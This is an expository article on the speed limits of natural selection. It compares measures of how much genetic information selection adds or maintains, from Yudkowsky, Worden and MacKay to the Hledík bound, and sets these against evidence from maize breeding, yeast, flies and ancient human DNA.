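Worden also objects that a genome with G bits has only about G levels of fitness, which could express at most log₂(G) bits, or 27 when G is 10^8. This would be correct if all levels were equally likely by chance, but high levels are extremely rare. Hledík and colleagues simulated selection on a trait that was the sum of 1,000 sites, which has 1,001 levels and could express about ten bits by Worden's argument. Selection kept 88 bits of information in the trait, measured relative to what chance would produce.

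Phil Goetz, another critic of Yudkowsky's one-bit limit, counted the information needed to choose the survivors. If a population is divided arbitrarily into two groups, learning which is fitter on average gives one bit, but selection also determines which organisms belong to each group. Ranking n organisms takes about n log₂(n) bits. Subtracting the bits needed to rank the organisms within each half leaves about n, so Goetz concluded that killing the less fit half gives the population about n bits, or one per organism.

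Yudkowsky had objected to a similar calculation by Wei Dai. He accepted that choosing exactly which individuals die could encode a message of that length, but said that this was not the amount that ends up in the gene frequencies of a sexual population. He was right, because if chance alone decides which half survives, listing the survivors takes just as many bits, yet the species becomes no better adapted. Goetz noted that n bits spread over n genomes is only one bit per genome. He thought it was more important that each death removes more than one harmful mutation.

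The table compares the four counts for one round of selection. It uses the earlier example of 10,000 genes with 75% of copies good, and assumes that the better half of 100,000 offspring survives.

| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Halvings of the number of offspring (Yudkowsky's selection pressure) | 1 bit |
| Extra good copies in the average genome (MacKay's fitness) | 35 |
| Increased similarity, summed over all genes (Worden's measure) | 55 bits |
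| Information needed to list the survivors (Goetz) | about 100,000 bits |

In the comments on *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Scott Aaronson also distinguished the number of bits that are chosen from the number that are useful. He imagined a program in which many bits arise at random or follow from earlier bits, while a programmer has only K chances to set a bit as they wish. In one sense the finished program contains at most K bits of meaningful information, but nearly all of its bits might do something useful. Yudkowsky agreed that this could happen in genomes. For example, when a gene is duplicated and one copy changes slightly, the organism gains a second working protein with far fewer selected changes than the gene has bases. He therefore said that his limit of one bit per generation did not apply to the number of altered bases.

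After the exchange with Goetz, Yudkowsky thought the remaining question was whether conditions in nature are more like Worden's model or MacKay's. He had earlier favoured an average of about one bit per generation, because it seemed to fit the history of life and nobody sees species gaining thousands of bits per generation. But a low average over hundreds of millions of years is compatible with much faster gains over short periods. Populations may spend most of that time near the best design within reach or short of useful variants, and they would then gain little even if selection could add thousands of bits per generation.

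## A general bound on genetic information

Kimura, Worden and MacKay each measured information differently, which makes their limits hard to compare. In 2022 Hledík and colleagues proposed a definition that covers most of the earlier ones, and used it to prove a limit on how fast a population can gain information. This limit depends on the population size, N, and on how much fitness varies within the population. It can be N times as high as Kimura's or Worden's.

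### Evolution with and without selection

Imagine running evolution many times from the same starting point. Chance makes every run come out differently. Now imagine another set of runs with the same population size and mutation rate, but in which every individual is equally likely to reproduce. Hledík and colleagues define information as the difference between the two sets of outcomes. If an outcome u has probability ψ(u) with selection and φ(u) without it, the information is

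D = Σ ψ(u) log₂(ψ(u)/φ(u)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If selection puts the same base at a site in every run, and chance alone would put it there in a quarter of runs, D is log₂(4), or two bits. If selection determines n sites in this way and leaves the rest of the genome to chance, D is 2n bits. Drift can make all members of a population alike, which counts as information in Worden's measure. This uniformity adds nothing to D, because drift produces it in the runs without selection too.

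The outcome can be the state of the whole population (the frequency of every genotype), the genotype of one randomly chosen individual, or that individual's phenotype. The information at these levels is D(X), D(G) and D(Z), and

D(X) ≥ D(G) ≥ D(Z).

Selection can affect an individual's genotype only by changing the population the individual comes from, and can affect the phenotype only through the genotype.

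*Genetic information and biological optimization* (Hledík, 2024) gives an example with one gene in a population of 40. The gene has two variants, one with a 5% advantage, and mutation turns each into the other at a rate of 0.5% per generation. In the long run, a randomly chosen individual has the better variant half the time without selection and about 85% of the time with it, which makes D(G) 0.4 bits. D(X) is 0.8 bits, because selection also makes populations with both variants less common. If the gene affects a trait that also varies for other reasons, D(Z) is below 0.4 bits, because the trait doesn't reliably indicate which variant an individual has.

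### Deriving the bound

The proof compares two successive generations. There are two ways to split up the total effect of selection on the pair:

D(now) + D(next | now) = D(next) + D(now | next).

D(next | now) is the divergence that selection adds in one generation, given the present population. D(now | next) is the part of selection's effect on the present population that makes no difference to the next one. Since D(now | next) can't be negative, the gain, D(next) − D(now), is at most D(next | now).

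To calculate this upper limit, suppose that each member of the next generation gets its parents by random draws from the present one. Without selection, a draw picks genotype g with a probability equal to its share of the population, x_g. With selection, the probability is x_g w_g, where w_g is the genotype's relative fitness. The divergence between the two for a single draw is

C = Σ x_g w_g log₂(w_g).

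Hledík and colleagues call C the cost of selection. The draws are independent, so their divergences add up. An asexual population of N requires N draws, and a sexual one requires 2N. Averaging over the possible states of the population gives

gain per generation ≤ kN⟨C⟩,

where k is 1 without sex and 2 with it. Mutation and recombination come after the choice of parents and work in the same way whether or not there is selection, so they cannot increase the divergence. The factor of 2 comes from selecting two parents for each child. If selection acts on the offspring instead, the limit in a sexual population is N times the cost among the offspring.

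C is zero when everyone has the same fitness. If only a share α of the population breeds and all breeders are equally fit, C is −log₂(α), or one bit when half the population breeds. When selection is weak, C is about V/(2 ln 2), where V is the variance in relative fitness. With a standard deviation of 10%, V is 0.01 and C is about 0.0072 bits, so a sexual population of 10,000 can gain at most 144 bits per generation. Fertility also limits C, which cannot exceed three bits if no individual can leave more than eight times the average number of offspring.

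With one bit of cost and no sex, the bound is N bits per generation, which is similar to Phil Goetz's count of one bit per organism. The actual gain can be far below this bound. A population that has stopped adapting gains nothing, even though its members still differ in fitness. Hledík shows that when changes are small and gradual, a population can reach the bound only momentarily, for instance when selection exactly opposes all other forces combined and is twice as strong.

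### Why weak selection is efficient

Kimura's and Worden's limits allow about one bit of information per bit of cost, whereas this one allows up to N. A single new mutation shows how both can be right. Without selection, it has a 1/N chance of reaching fixation. If selection raises that chance to P, the information gained by the time the mutation is fixed or lost is

P log₂(NP) + (1 − P) log₂[N(1 − P)/(N − 1)].

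The total cost follows from the relation behind Ewens's estimate, which is that the variance in fitness a variant causes in each generation equals s times its average rise in frequency. Over the variant's whole history, its frequency rises by P − 1/N on average, so the cost is about s(P − 1/N)/(2 ln 2). The table gives the results for an asexual population of 10,000, using Kimura's formula for P.

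| Advantage of the mutation | Chance of fixation | Information gained (bits) | Total cost (bits) | Information per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.023% | 0.00009 | 0.0000000095 | 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0059 | 0.0000014 | 4,300 |
| 3% | 5.8% | 0.45 | 0.0013 | 360 |
| Only carriers can breed | 100% | 13.3 | 13.3 | 1 |

The last row is the case that Kimura assumed, and gives his 13.3 bits.

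Strong selection is inefficient because most of the cost of selection arises after the mutation is already very likely to fix. A mutation with a 3% advantage is almost certain to fix once there are 100 copies, or 1% of this population. Some 99% of the cost comes after that point, when selection makes the mutation spread faster but not much more likely to fix. Hledík and colleagues calculated that selection which weakened as the mutation became common could achieve the same chance of fixation at considerably lower cost.

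Weak selection has almost no effect on one gene, but its effects add up over many genes. Nick Barton had already found a special case of the N-fold advantage in 2017, and Kimura found a similar dependence on N in a different setting in 1995. Worden's limit remains correct for a population without recombination whose genotype frequencies change deterministically under selection. Worden extended the limit to finite populations, but Hledík shows that drift can make it fail there.

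### 600 bits per generation

Hledík and colleagues apply the bound to a hypothetical population with an effective size of 10,000, two selected parents per child and a cost of 0.03 bits, equivalent to preventing the least fit 2% of the population from breeding. The limit is 2 × 10,000 × 0.03, or 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that is 6 × 10⁸ bits, a tenth of what the human genome could hold. At Kimura's rate of 0.29 bits per generation, the same gain would take about two billion generations.

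They doubt that anything like this happened. Some selection was probably strong and therefore costly, and selection that changed direction would have undone earlier gains.

Their model of a single gene suggests a more serious obstacle. When a population starts without selection and mutations are rare, information builds up over roughly 1/μ generations, because most of the useful variants must first arise by mutation. With a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸, that takes 100 million generations, a hundred times longer than the hypothetical case allows. The figure of 600 bits therefore shows only that the variation in fitness would not have prevented such a gain, not that mutation could have supplied the variants.

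### Fisher's theorem and limits from physics

The link between variation in fitness and the speed of evolution goes back to Fisher's 1930 fundamental theorem of natural selection. It states that selection raises average fitness at a rate equal to the additive variance in fitness, which is the part that comes from the separate effects of genes. For a single variant, this follows from the same relation as before, because average fitness rises by s times the increase in the variant's frequency. If additive variation gives fitness a standard deviation of 10%, selection raises average fitness by 1% per generation.

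Offspring must also inherit their parents' fitness unchanged for the average to rise by this much. *Genomic mutation rates that neutralize adaptive evolution and natural selection* (2012) points out that harmful mutations can cancel the whole increase. In the same example, one new mutation per birth that lowers fitness by 1% would cancel it.

Physicists have derived similar limits for other traits. Hoshino, Nagayama and colleagues (2022), in *A geometric speed limit for acceleration by natural selection in evolutionary processes*, start from the Price equation, which states that a trait's average changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the trait and fitness. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the average can move by at most

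(standard deviation of the trait) × (standard deviation of fitness)

per generation. If birds' beaks vary in depth with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and fitness has a standard deviation of 10%, average depth can change by at most 0.1 mm. Fitness here means the growth rate of each type's numbers, including additions by mutation.

Hoshino and colleagues also derived a limit that treats selection and mutation separately. The speed of change must lie within a certain distance of the speed that selection alone would produce, and that distance depends on how strongly mutation is changing the population. Early in evolution, in simulations with growth rates up to 100 times the mutation rates, this limit was closer to the true speed than the simpler limit was.

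The limit on a trait's speed helps explain the factor N in the bound on information. Suppose that 100 uncorrelated traits are under equal selection and together account for all the variation in fitness. If fitness has a standard deviation of 10%, selection moves each trait's average by only 0.01 of the trait's standard deviation per generation. In an asexual population of 10,000, drift moves each average by about as much, in a random direction. Distinguishing the shift due to selection from drift provides 0.72 bits per trait, or 72 bits in total, which equals N × C. In a population of 100, drift would be ten times as large, and the same shift would provide only 0.72 bits across all 100 traits.

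All these results take the variance in fitness as given. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) stresses that the Price equation is a statistical identity that holds for any process of change, so it cannot by itself predict how a population will evolve. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) likewise traces the mathematics behind such speed limits to simple definitions. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives from Fisher's theorem that, without mutation, average fitness rises only until the fittest of the original genotypes has taken over. The variance is then zero. How much variance a population sustains depends on the balance between mutation, which creates it, and selection, which uses it up. *Beneficial mutation-selection balance and the effect of linkage on positive selection* studies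 this balance.

### The cost of keeping information

Even a population that has stopped adapting needs selection to counter new mutations. Hledík and colleagues calculated the cost for a gene with two variants. Under strong selection, nearly everyone has the better variant and the gene holds about one bit. Harmful mutations arise in Nμ individuals per generation, and removing each costs about 1/(N ln 2), so the cost per gene is μ/ln(2). The population can therefore maintain

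ln(2)/μ bits per unit of cost.

At a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸ and a cost of one bit, the bound is 69 million bits. Haldane's formula gave the same number of sites for a population in which half the offspring survive.

Under weak selection, the better variant is only slightly more common than the other in the long run. If mutation is also rare, the gene holds about N²s²/(2 ln 2) bits at a cost of about Nμs²/(2 ln 2). The cost is low because everyone has the same variant most of the time, which leaves no differences in fitness. Dividing the information by the cost gives N/μ, and allowing for more frequent mutation gives

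N/[μ(1 + 4Nμ)] bits per unit of cost.

With N = 10,000 and μ = 10⁻⁸, this is about 10¹² bits, or some 14,000 times as many as under strong selection.

To test whether the result holds for many genes together, Hledík and colleagues used the simulation mentioned earlier, in which selection kept 88 bits of information in a trait that depended on 1,000 genes. The population had 40 individuals, the genes recombined freely, and each good variant raised fitness by 1%. The mutation rate was 0.0005 per gene. Selection needed only 0.0012 bits per generation to maintain the 88 bits, a ratio of 71,000. The formula for weak selection gives 74,000, and the one for strong selection gives about 1,400. Each gene held just 0.088 bits, which corresponds to having the good variant about 67% of the time, or an average of about 670 good variants per genome. Without selection, a genome would have about 500, give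 or take 16, so an average of 670 is extremely unlikely to arise by chance.

In simulations with 10,000 genes, the advantage shrank when the cost reached about 0.1 bits. Good variants then often disappeared because they happened to be in individuals with bad variants of other genes. Very strong selection maintained less information than moderate selection, and populations without recombination maintained less at any given cost.

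Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, had used a different method to compare sexual and asexual populations. He imagined a prisoner, Alice, who can send messages only by breeding fruit flies. She chooses which flies reproduce over many generations, then releases them. Her friend Bob catches one and reads its genome. The most information she can send measures how much selection can put into a genome. Because Bob catches only one fly, Alice can't spread her message over the whole population, which rules out counts like Goetz's.

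In Watkins's model, a genome is a string of ones and zeros, and Alice breeds from the half of the flies that best match a target string. She can make every fly match exactly if the genome is no longer than about ln(2)/μ bits, where μ is the error rate, as in Eigen's theory. With recombination, she can send far more information by using a very long genome and controlling each position only loosely. The capacity is then about 0.11/μ². With an error rate of one in a thousand, the capacity rises from 693 bits to about 115,000. In a genome of ten million positions, each position would match the target only about 56% of the time. The population needs to be larger than about 1/(4μ), or 250 flies.

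Without recombination, offspring differ from their parents only by new mutations. Even if Alice breeds every new generation from the single best fly, the capacity is only of the order of ln(N)/μ bits, so increasing the population from a thousand to a billion triples it.

Hledík and colleagues derived a general limit on gains but could not derive one on maintenance. Their formula for weak selection assumes genes with additive effects and free recombination, and they don't know whether another kind of selection could maintain more at the same cost. Maintenance could be harder when genes lie close together on a chromosome or when their effects depend on one another. For real organisms, the limit given by the formula is often too high to be informative. At a cost of 0.01 bits, the population of 10,000 described above could maintain 10 billion bits, but the human genome can hold only 6 billion.

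### Bits and good design

Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, object to measuring information by comparison with evolution without selection. Suppose a gene has two variants, and mutation is so biased that without selection the rarer one would be present only one time in 1,000. If selection fixes it, D is about ten bits, although a choice between two options can convey at most one bit. At the level of the genotype, D cannot exceed this kind of limit if all genotypes are equally common without selection, as Hledík and colleagues assume in their examples. Mutation rates in real organisms are uneven, however, so D depends partly on mutation.

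Their other objection concerns epistasis. In the most extreme case, changing one base alters the effect of every other base, and the fitness landscape is full of minor peaks. A population that starts from a random genome of five million bases will get stuck on one of these peaks after only about 17 useful mutations. Any single change would then lower its fitness, so selection preserves every base, even though nearly the whole sequence is still random. If every run starts from the same genome and ends on the same peak, D approaches ten million bits.

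The result is very different if each run starts from its own random genome, because the runs then end on different peaks. About one genotype in 15 million is a peak, so D would be only about 24 bits if all peaks were equally likely.

Peck and Waxman prefer a measure that is roughly the negative logarithm of the share of possible types at least as fit as a given type. By that measure, a low fitness peak scores few bits, however firmly selection holds a population there. D is a sound measure of how much selection controls the outcome of evolution, but a population can have a high D and a poor design.

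## When natural selection is fast

How fast a population adapts depends mainly on its supply of useful variants and on how easily it can combine them. In the earlier example, a mutation with a 3% advantage in a population of 100,000 took about 50,000 generations to arise and survive, but only 768 to spread. A population that already contains the variant skips the longer stage.

### Standing variation

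Standing variation is the genetic variation already present when selection begins. Animal and plant breeders depend on it, and they predict how fast a trait will change with the breeder's equation:

R = h²S.

The selection differential, S, is the difference between a trait's average in the chosen parents and its average in the whole population. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variance that comes from the additive effects of genes. The response, R, is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

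Suppose a field of maize averages 11% protein, and a farmer sows only kernels from ears that average 12.5%. S is 1.5 percentage points, and if the heritability is 0.4, the next crop will average 11.6%. The other 0.9 points of the parents' advantage came from things like better soil, which their offspring do not inherit.

Such steps add up quickly. If the farmer always keeps the best fifth of a bell-shaped distribution, S is 1.4 standard deviations and R is 0.56. After ten generations, the average plant would be 5.6 standard deviations above the original average, if the variation lasted. Only about one plant in 90 million would have been that good at the start.

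This needs no new mutations. The good variants can all be common at the start, while plants that have most of them are rare. Suppose that G genes have equal effects, that each plant has one copy of each gene, and that half the copies are good. The best possible genotype is then √G standard deviations above the average, by the same arithmetic as MacKay's √G result. That is 7 standard deviations for 50 genes and 71 for 5,000.

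Since 1896, researchers in Illinois have been testing how long such a response can last by selecting maize for high or low protein and for high or low oil. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* gives the results after 100 generations. Protein started at 8–12% and had risen to 32% in one line and fallen to 4% in another. Oil started at 4–6% and had risen to 20% in one line and fallen to 1% in another.

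The high-protein line hardly slowed down. According to *The Effects of Selection* (1915), it rose from 10.9% to 14.83% in about the first 17 years, or about 0.23 percentage points a year. To reach 32% by generation 100, it must have gained about 0.21 points a year after that. The low-protein line lost about 0.19 points a year at first but less than 0.05 a year later.

The low lines still had genetic variation when they stopped responding to selection. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* notes that the low-oil line had almost no oil left to lose, and that the low-protein line was presumably at the minimum a seed needs to survive. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* reports that the low lines responded rapidly when researchers reversed the direction of selection after 48 generations.

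A trait that depended on a few genes would have stopped responding to selection once the good variants were fixed. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* describes a cross between the high-oil and low-oil lines in which at least 50 regions of the genome affected oil content, each accounting for no more than 2% of the difference. New mutations may also have contributed over the century.

The Illinois experiment is good evidence that selection can move a trait far outside its original range. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens in nature, where a plant with 32% protein would also have to compete for light, resist disease and set enough seed. Breeders protect their plants from most of these demands.

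### Clonal interference

Without recombination, useful mutations that arise in different lineages compete, and most are lost. Biologists call this clonal interference, and it greatly reduces the benefit of a large population.

*Beneficial mutation-selection balance and the effect of linkage on positive selection* calculates the effect. Suppose each individual has a chance U_b per generation of producing a useful mutation with advantage s. A population of N then produces NU_b such mutations per generation. In this model, a share s of them survive drift, and each that does adds s to fitness. If they don't interfere with one another, average fitness rises by

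NU_b s²

per generation, so a population ten times as large adapts ten times as fast.

That holds only while NU_b is well below 1/ln(Ns). In larger populations, the next successful mutation appears before the last one finishes spreading, so some individuals have several more useful mutations than the average. If the fittest group is q mutations ahead of the average, its advantage is qs.

As this group takes over, average fitness catches up with it, so its mean advantage over the period is about qs/2. The group takes about 2 ln(Ns)/(qs) generations to grow to a large share of the population, and average fitness rises by qs in that time. Average fitness therefore rises by about (qs)²/(2 ln(Ns)) per generation.

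Meanwhile, the fittest group produces mutants that are fitter still. A new leading group appears about every ln(s/U_b)/(qs) generations and moves the front forward by s, so the front moves at a speed of qs²/ln(s/U_b). If the front moved faster than the average, the lead would keep growing and the average would speed up. In the long run, the two speeds must be equal, which gives q = 2 ln(Ns)/ln(s/U_b) and

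speed = 2s² ln(Ns)/[ln(s/U_b)]².

The speed now depends only on the logarithm of the population size. With s = 1% and U_b = 1 in 100,000, increasing the population from a million to ten billion only doubles the speed. The larger population produces 10,000 times as many useful mutations, but nearly all of them arise in individuals that are less fit than the leading ones and whose descendants will die out. Raising the mutation rate doesn't help much either, for a similar reason.

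*The speed of evolution in large asexual populations* (2009) reports that some early calculations set an absolute limit on how fast asexual populations could evolve, whereas the speed of sexual populations grew in proportion to population size, N. The logarithmic formula removes that limit, though in practice the difference is small. The formula assumes that all useful mutations have the same effect, that their effects add up and that the supply of them never runs out.

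### How far recombination raises the limit

Sex can combine useful mutations only if recombination separates them from their neighbours. Genes on different chromosomes separate easily, but those close together on one chromosome are usually inherited together for many generations. If a useful mutation arises near a variant that is already spreading, but on a copy of the chromosome without that variant, the mutation may disappear before crossing-over joins the two.

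Geneticists measure this kind of distance in Morgans. One Morgan is a length of chromosome in which an average of one crossover occurs per generation, and a centimorgan is a hundredth of that. Weissman and Barton (2012), in *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*, calculated how many useful mutations can reach fixation per Morgan per generation. If the number would be λ₀ without interference, the actual number is about

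λ = λ₀/(1 + 2λ₀).

Interference prevents only a sixth of the population's potential replacements when λ₀ is 0.1, but two thirds when λ₀ is 1. In this formula, λ cannot exceed a half, or one replacement per centimorgan every 200 generations, however large λ₀ becomes. In simulations, Weissman and Barton found that the rate can rise above this value, but only very slowly.

*The rate of adaptation in large sexual populations with linear chromosomes* (Weissman and Hallatschek, 2013) explains why the limit depends so little on population size. It treats a chromosome as a string of short stretches, each of which behaves like a small asexual genome because crossovers within it are too rare to matter. Within each stretch, adaptation speeds up only logarithmically as mutations increase. More crossing-over divides the chromosome into more stretches, so the rate of adaptation is roughly proportional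 to the rate of crossing-over.

The table applies these formulas to a genome of ten Morgans, with s = 1% and U_b = 1 in 100,000. It gives the number of useful mutations fixed per 1,000 generations and leaves out the weaker interference between distant genes.

| Population size | If mutations never interfered | Without recombination | With recombination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 million | 100 | 3.9 | 98 |
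| 100 million | 10,000 | 5.8 | 3,300 |
| 10 billion | 1 million | 7.7 | 5,000 |

Sex makes no difference to the rate of evolution in the smallest population, where useful mutations are too rare for sex to combine them. In a population of 100 million, it raises the rate more than 500-fold.

Human chromosomes add up to about 35 Morgans, so the limit for our species would be about 17 replacements per generation, over 5,000 times Haldane's rate. No human population is likely to have come near this limit. Weissman and Barton assumed an endless supply of useful mutations and no harmful ones. *Genetic draft, selective interference, and population genetics of rapid adaptation* (2013) concludes that recombination does not limit adaptation in most species that always reproduce sexually, unless the spreading variants cluster in certain regions.

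Harmful mutations slow adaptation, but apparently not by much. *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance* simulated populations of 20,000 with 23 chromosomes and two new harmful mutations per birth. The mutations modestly increased the number of generations needed for a 10% rise in fitness.

### Yeast with and without sex

Yeast can reproduce sexually or asexually, so the two can be compared directly. In *Sex speeds adaptation by altering the dynamics of molecular evolution*, McDonald, Rice and Desai (2016) grew six sexual and 12 asexual populations for about 1,000 generations. Each population had an effective size of about 100,000 and began from a single clone, so it had no initial genetic variation. The sexual populations mated once every 90 generations and reproduced asexually in between.

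Even this occasional mating made the sexual populations adapt significantly faster than the asexual ones. Each sexual population consisted of two subpopulations, one of each mating type, so it might have adapted faster simply because it was larger. To check this, the researchers also grew asexual lines made up of two subpopulations, which they mixed every 90 generations. These adapted no faster than the other asexual lines.

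McDonald and colleagues then sequenced four sexual and four asexual populations every 90 generations. In the asexual populations, groups of mutations that happened to share a genome rose and fell together. Once a mutation had become common enough to detect, its chance of fixation was about the same whether or not it changed a protein, which suggests that selection did little to separate useful mutations from useless ones. Fewer mutations reached fixation in the sexual populations, and nearly all of those changed a protein.

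Some of the mutations that became fixed in asexual populations were clearly harmful. They spread because they were in the same genome as a beneficial mutation that more than made up for them. The team found no harmful mutations that had become fixed in sexual populations. One mutation that became fixed in a sexual population lowered fitness in the ancestral strain, but it was beneficial in combination with the other mutations that had evolved by then.

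Sex therefore speeds up adaptation in two ways, by combining useful mutations and by freeing them from harmful ones. The experiment did not directly measure how fast a population could adapt if it mated every generation. It also began without standing variation. *Embracing Complexity*, a review of yeast experiments that did include it, reports that existing variants respond to selection before new mutations do.

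### Large populations and borrowed variants

A very large population may not need standing variation, because every simple mutation arises often. In a population of a billion, the wait for a given mutation with a 3% advantage falls from 50,000 generations to five. The first successful copy then takes about 500 generations to become common, and about 100 other copies arise and survive in the meantime. The population therefore adapts through several independent copies of the same mutation, although the earliest leave most of the descendants.

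Karasov, Messer and Petrov (2010), in *Evidence that Adaptation in Drosophila Is Not Limited by Mutation*, found this pattern in fruit flies exposed to insecticides. Several resistant versions of one gene had evolved within individual populations, and some versions had more than one change. This would have been very unlikely if the populations were as small as geneticists believed. The team concluded that the effective population size relevant to fast adaptation is at least 100 times larger.

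The older estimates came from the amount of genetic variation in the flies, which mostly reflects the times when a population was smallest. Suppose a population numbers 100 million in 99 of every 100 generations but falls to 10,000 in the other. In the long run, it drifts as much as a constant population of about one million. But a useful mutation that appears when the population is large can arise in any of 100 million flies, and if it spreads quickly, it may be common before the next crash.

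This reasoning works best for changes that need only one or two mutations and bring a large benefit. It is less clear whether the supply of mutations limits adaptation in general. *Is adaptation limited by mutation?* (Rousselle, Simion and colleagues, 2020) compared protein-coding genes in 50 animal species. Among closely related species, the more genetically diverse ones had higher rates of adaptive change, as expected if mutations were in short supply, but the relationship depended on the time scale.

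Small populations can also obtain variants through gene flow, the movement of genes between populations or between species that can still interbreed. If one immigrant per generation carries a variant with a 3% advantage, the variant will become established after about 17 generations on average, even if the mutation would have taken 50,000 generations to arise locally.

Modern humans gained some useful variants by interbreeding with archaic humans such as Neanderthals and Denisovans. *Understanding rare and common diseases in the context of human evolution* describes variants from this interbreeding that improved their carriers' survival.

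Gene flow can also undo local adaptation. If a fraction m of each generation are immigrants that lack a locally useful variant, selection can keep the variant only if its advantage s is greater than m. Otherwise immigration dilutes the variant faster than selection can increase it. When s is 3% and m is 1%, about two thirds of the population have the variant.

### Adaptation in bacteria, flies and wild animals

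The best-known measurements come from an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. All descend from the same strain, live in the same simple conditions and reproduce without recombination. After 50,000 generations, they were roughly 70% fitter than their ancestor, but they had made much of that gain in the first few thousand generations. They kept improving, but each improvement tended to be smaller than the last.

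Fruit fly populations with plenty of standing genetic variation can adapt within weeks. In *Direct observation of adaptive tracking on ecological time scales in Drosophila*, Rudman, Greenblum and colleagues (2022) kept ten genetically varied populations in outdoor cages from summer to late autumn, about ten generations, and sampled them monthly. The same variants rose or fell in frequency across the cages at dozens of independent places in the genome. Drift would have changed the cages in different directions, so this agreement is strong evidence of selection.

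*Census and phenotype data supporting Drosophila adaptive tracking* reports that the flies adapted measurably in every interval between samples, though each interval lasted only one to four generations. The direction of adaptation also kept changing, so some variants that became more common in one month became rarer in the next. A University of Pennsylvania report on the study mentions changes to 60% of the flies' genome. Most of the affected DNA was probably not itself under selection, since a spreading variant carries neighbouring DNA with it.

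*Drosophila melanogaster pigmentation demonstrates adaptive phenotypic parallelism over multiple spatiotemporal scales* reports a later experiment that followed a single visible trait, pigmentation. Flies collected late in the season were paler than those collected early in each of nine separate outdoor populations. Wild flies also became paler, by a similar amount.

Even without replicated experiments, researchers can estimate how much the members of a wild population differ genetically in fitness. By Fisher's theorem, the additive genetic variance in relative fitness is the rate at which selection raises average fitness. Bonnet, Morrissey and de Villemereuil (2022), in *Genetic variance in fitness indicates rapid contemporary adaptive evolution in wild animals*, estimated this variance from long-term records of 19 populations of birds and mammals. The estimates varied between populations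 but were often substantial, and on average they were twice as high as earlier ones.

Selection may push fitness upwards much faster than fitness actually rises. If the variance is 0.1, selection alone would raise average fitness by 10% per generation. A population that grew by 10% per generation would be 2.6 times as large after ten generations, and wild populations do not keep growing like this. A worsening environment or harmful mutations can cancel the gain. In a crowded habitat, an animal that competes better also gains at its neighbours' expense, so the whole population can become better at competing without growing. Bonnet and colleagues conclude that selection could partly offset the effects of current environmental change.

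### Selection in humans over the last 10,000 years

DNA from ancient skeletons lets geneticists track the frequency of a variant through time. The main difficulty is that migration also changes frequencies. *Unveiling recent and ongoing adaptive selection in human populations* gives the example of an apparent sign of selection in Native Americans, in genes involved in processing fats, which ancient DNA showed was largely an artefact.

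*Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study so far. It covers 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East who lived over a period of 18,000 years. For each of 9.7 million variants, the researchers tested whether the date when a person lived helped to predict their genotype, after allowing for how closely the people in the sample were related. A steady trend that ancestry cannot explain is a sign of directional selection, which pushes a variant's frequency consistently up or down.

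The team found 479 places in the genome where selection was more than 99% likely, with a median selection coefficient of 0.86%. No earlier study had found more than 21. A less strict test suggested at least 3,800. These counts depend on the team's threshold, because the raw results showed far more apparent selection than the standard test allows for. The team set the threshold at the point beyond which stronger signs of selection no longer made a variant more likely to affect traits in living people. Simulations supported this choice, but only 18 of the 38 places that earlier studies had identified outside the main immune region passed the new test.

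One of the fastest changes was in a variant that greatly increases the risk of coeliac disease. It rose from almost nothing to about 20% of gene copies in 4,000 years, with a selection coefficient of 4.4%. It lies among genes that help the body recognise microbes, so it may have protected people against some infection.

A typical variant in the study spread much more slowly. On the study's scale, a single copy gives half the benefit of two, so a variant with a selection coefficient of 0.86% would take about 2,100 generations to rise in frequency from 1% to 99%. At 29 years per generation, that is about 62,000 years. Selection in humans can therefore be widespread even if few variants replace their alternatives within 10,000 years.

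For each trait, Akbari and colleagues also added up the effects of many variants, as measured in people today. Over 10,000 years, the combined score for light skin rose by 1.8 standard deviations, while the score for body fat fell by about one. The score for performance in intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations, and most of that rise happened more than 2,000 years ago. The researchers warn that selection may have acted on a different trait. Many of the same variants also reduce the risk of type 2 diabetes, for instance.

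Even the score for skin colour changed by only 0.005 standard deviations per generation. The farmer in the maize example achieved 0.56, about a hundred times as much.

Akbari and colleagues also attribute only about 2% of changes in allele frequency to directional selection, and the rest to drift and fluctuating selection. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) studied 7,244 people from Europe, East Asia, South Asia, Africa and the Americas, and found 31 clear signals of selection, with many similarities between regions. They used a smaller sample and different methods from Akbari and colleagues, who found 479 signals, so the two counts don't necessarily conflict.

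### Why rates fall over longer intervals

In 1983 the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich compared several hundred published rates of evolution and found that rates measured over longer intervals were slower. Changes over a few years or decades were often thousands of times as fast as changes in the fossil record.

Reversals can produce this pattern even if selection is equally strong at all times. Suppose an animal's average weight fluctuates by up to 10% as good and bad decades alternate. Samples taken ten years apart may differ by 10%, which is 1% a year. Samples taken a million years apart may also differ by 10%, which gives a rate 100,000 times lower. If the weight instead changes direction at random and has no bounds, the expected difference grows with the square root of time, so the rate measured over an interval 100 times as long is ten times lower.

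The choice of cases is also biased, because researchers are more likely to study and publish short-term change when it is conspicuous, as in the darkening of the peppered moth.

In humans, a variant that raises the risk of tuberculosis rose in frequency from almost 0% to 9% between about 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3%, according to Akbari and colleagues. It rose by an average of 1.5 percentage points per 1,000 years and fell by an average of 2, but the reversal left a net change of only a third of a point per 1,000 years over the whole 9,000 years. Perhaps the direction changed because different diseases were common at different times.

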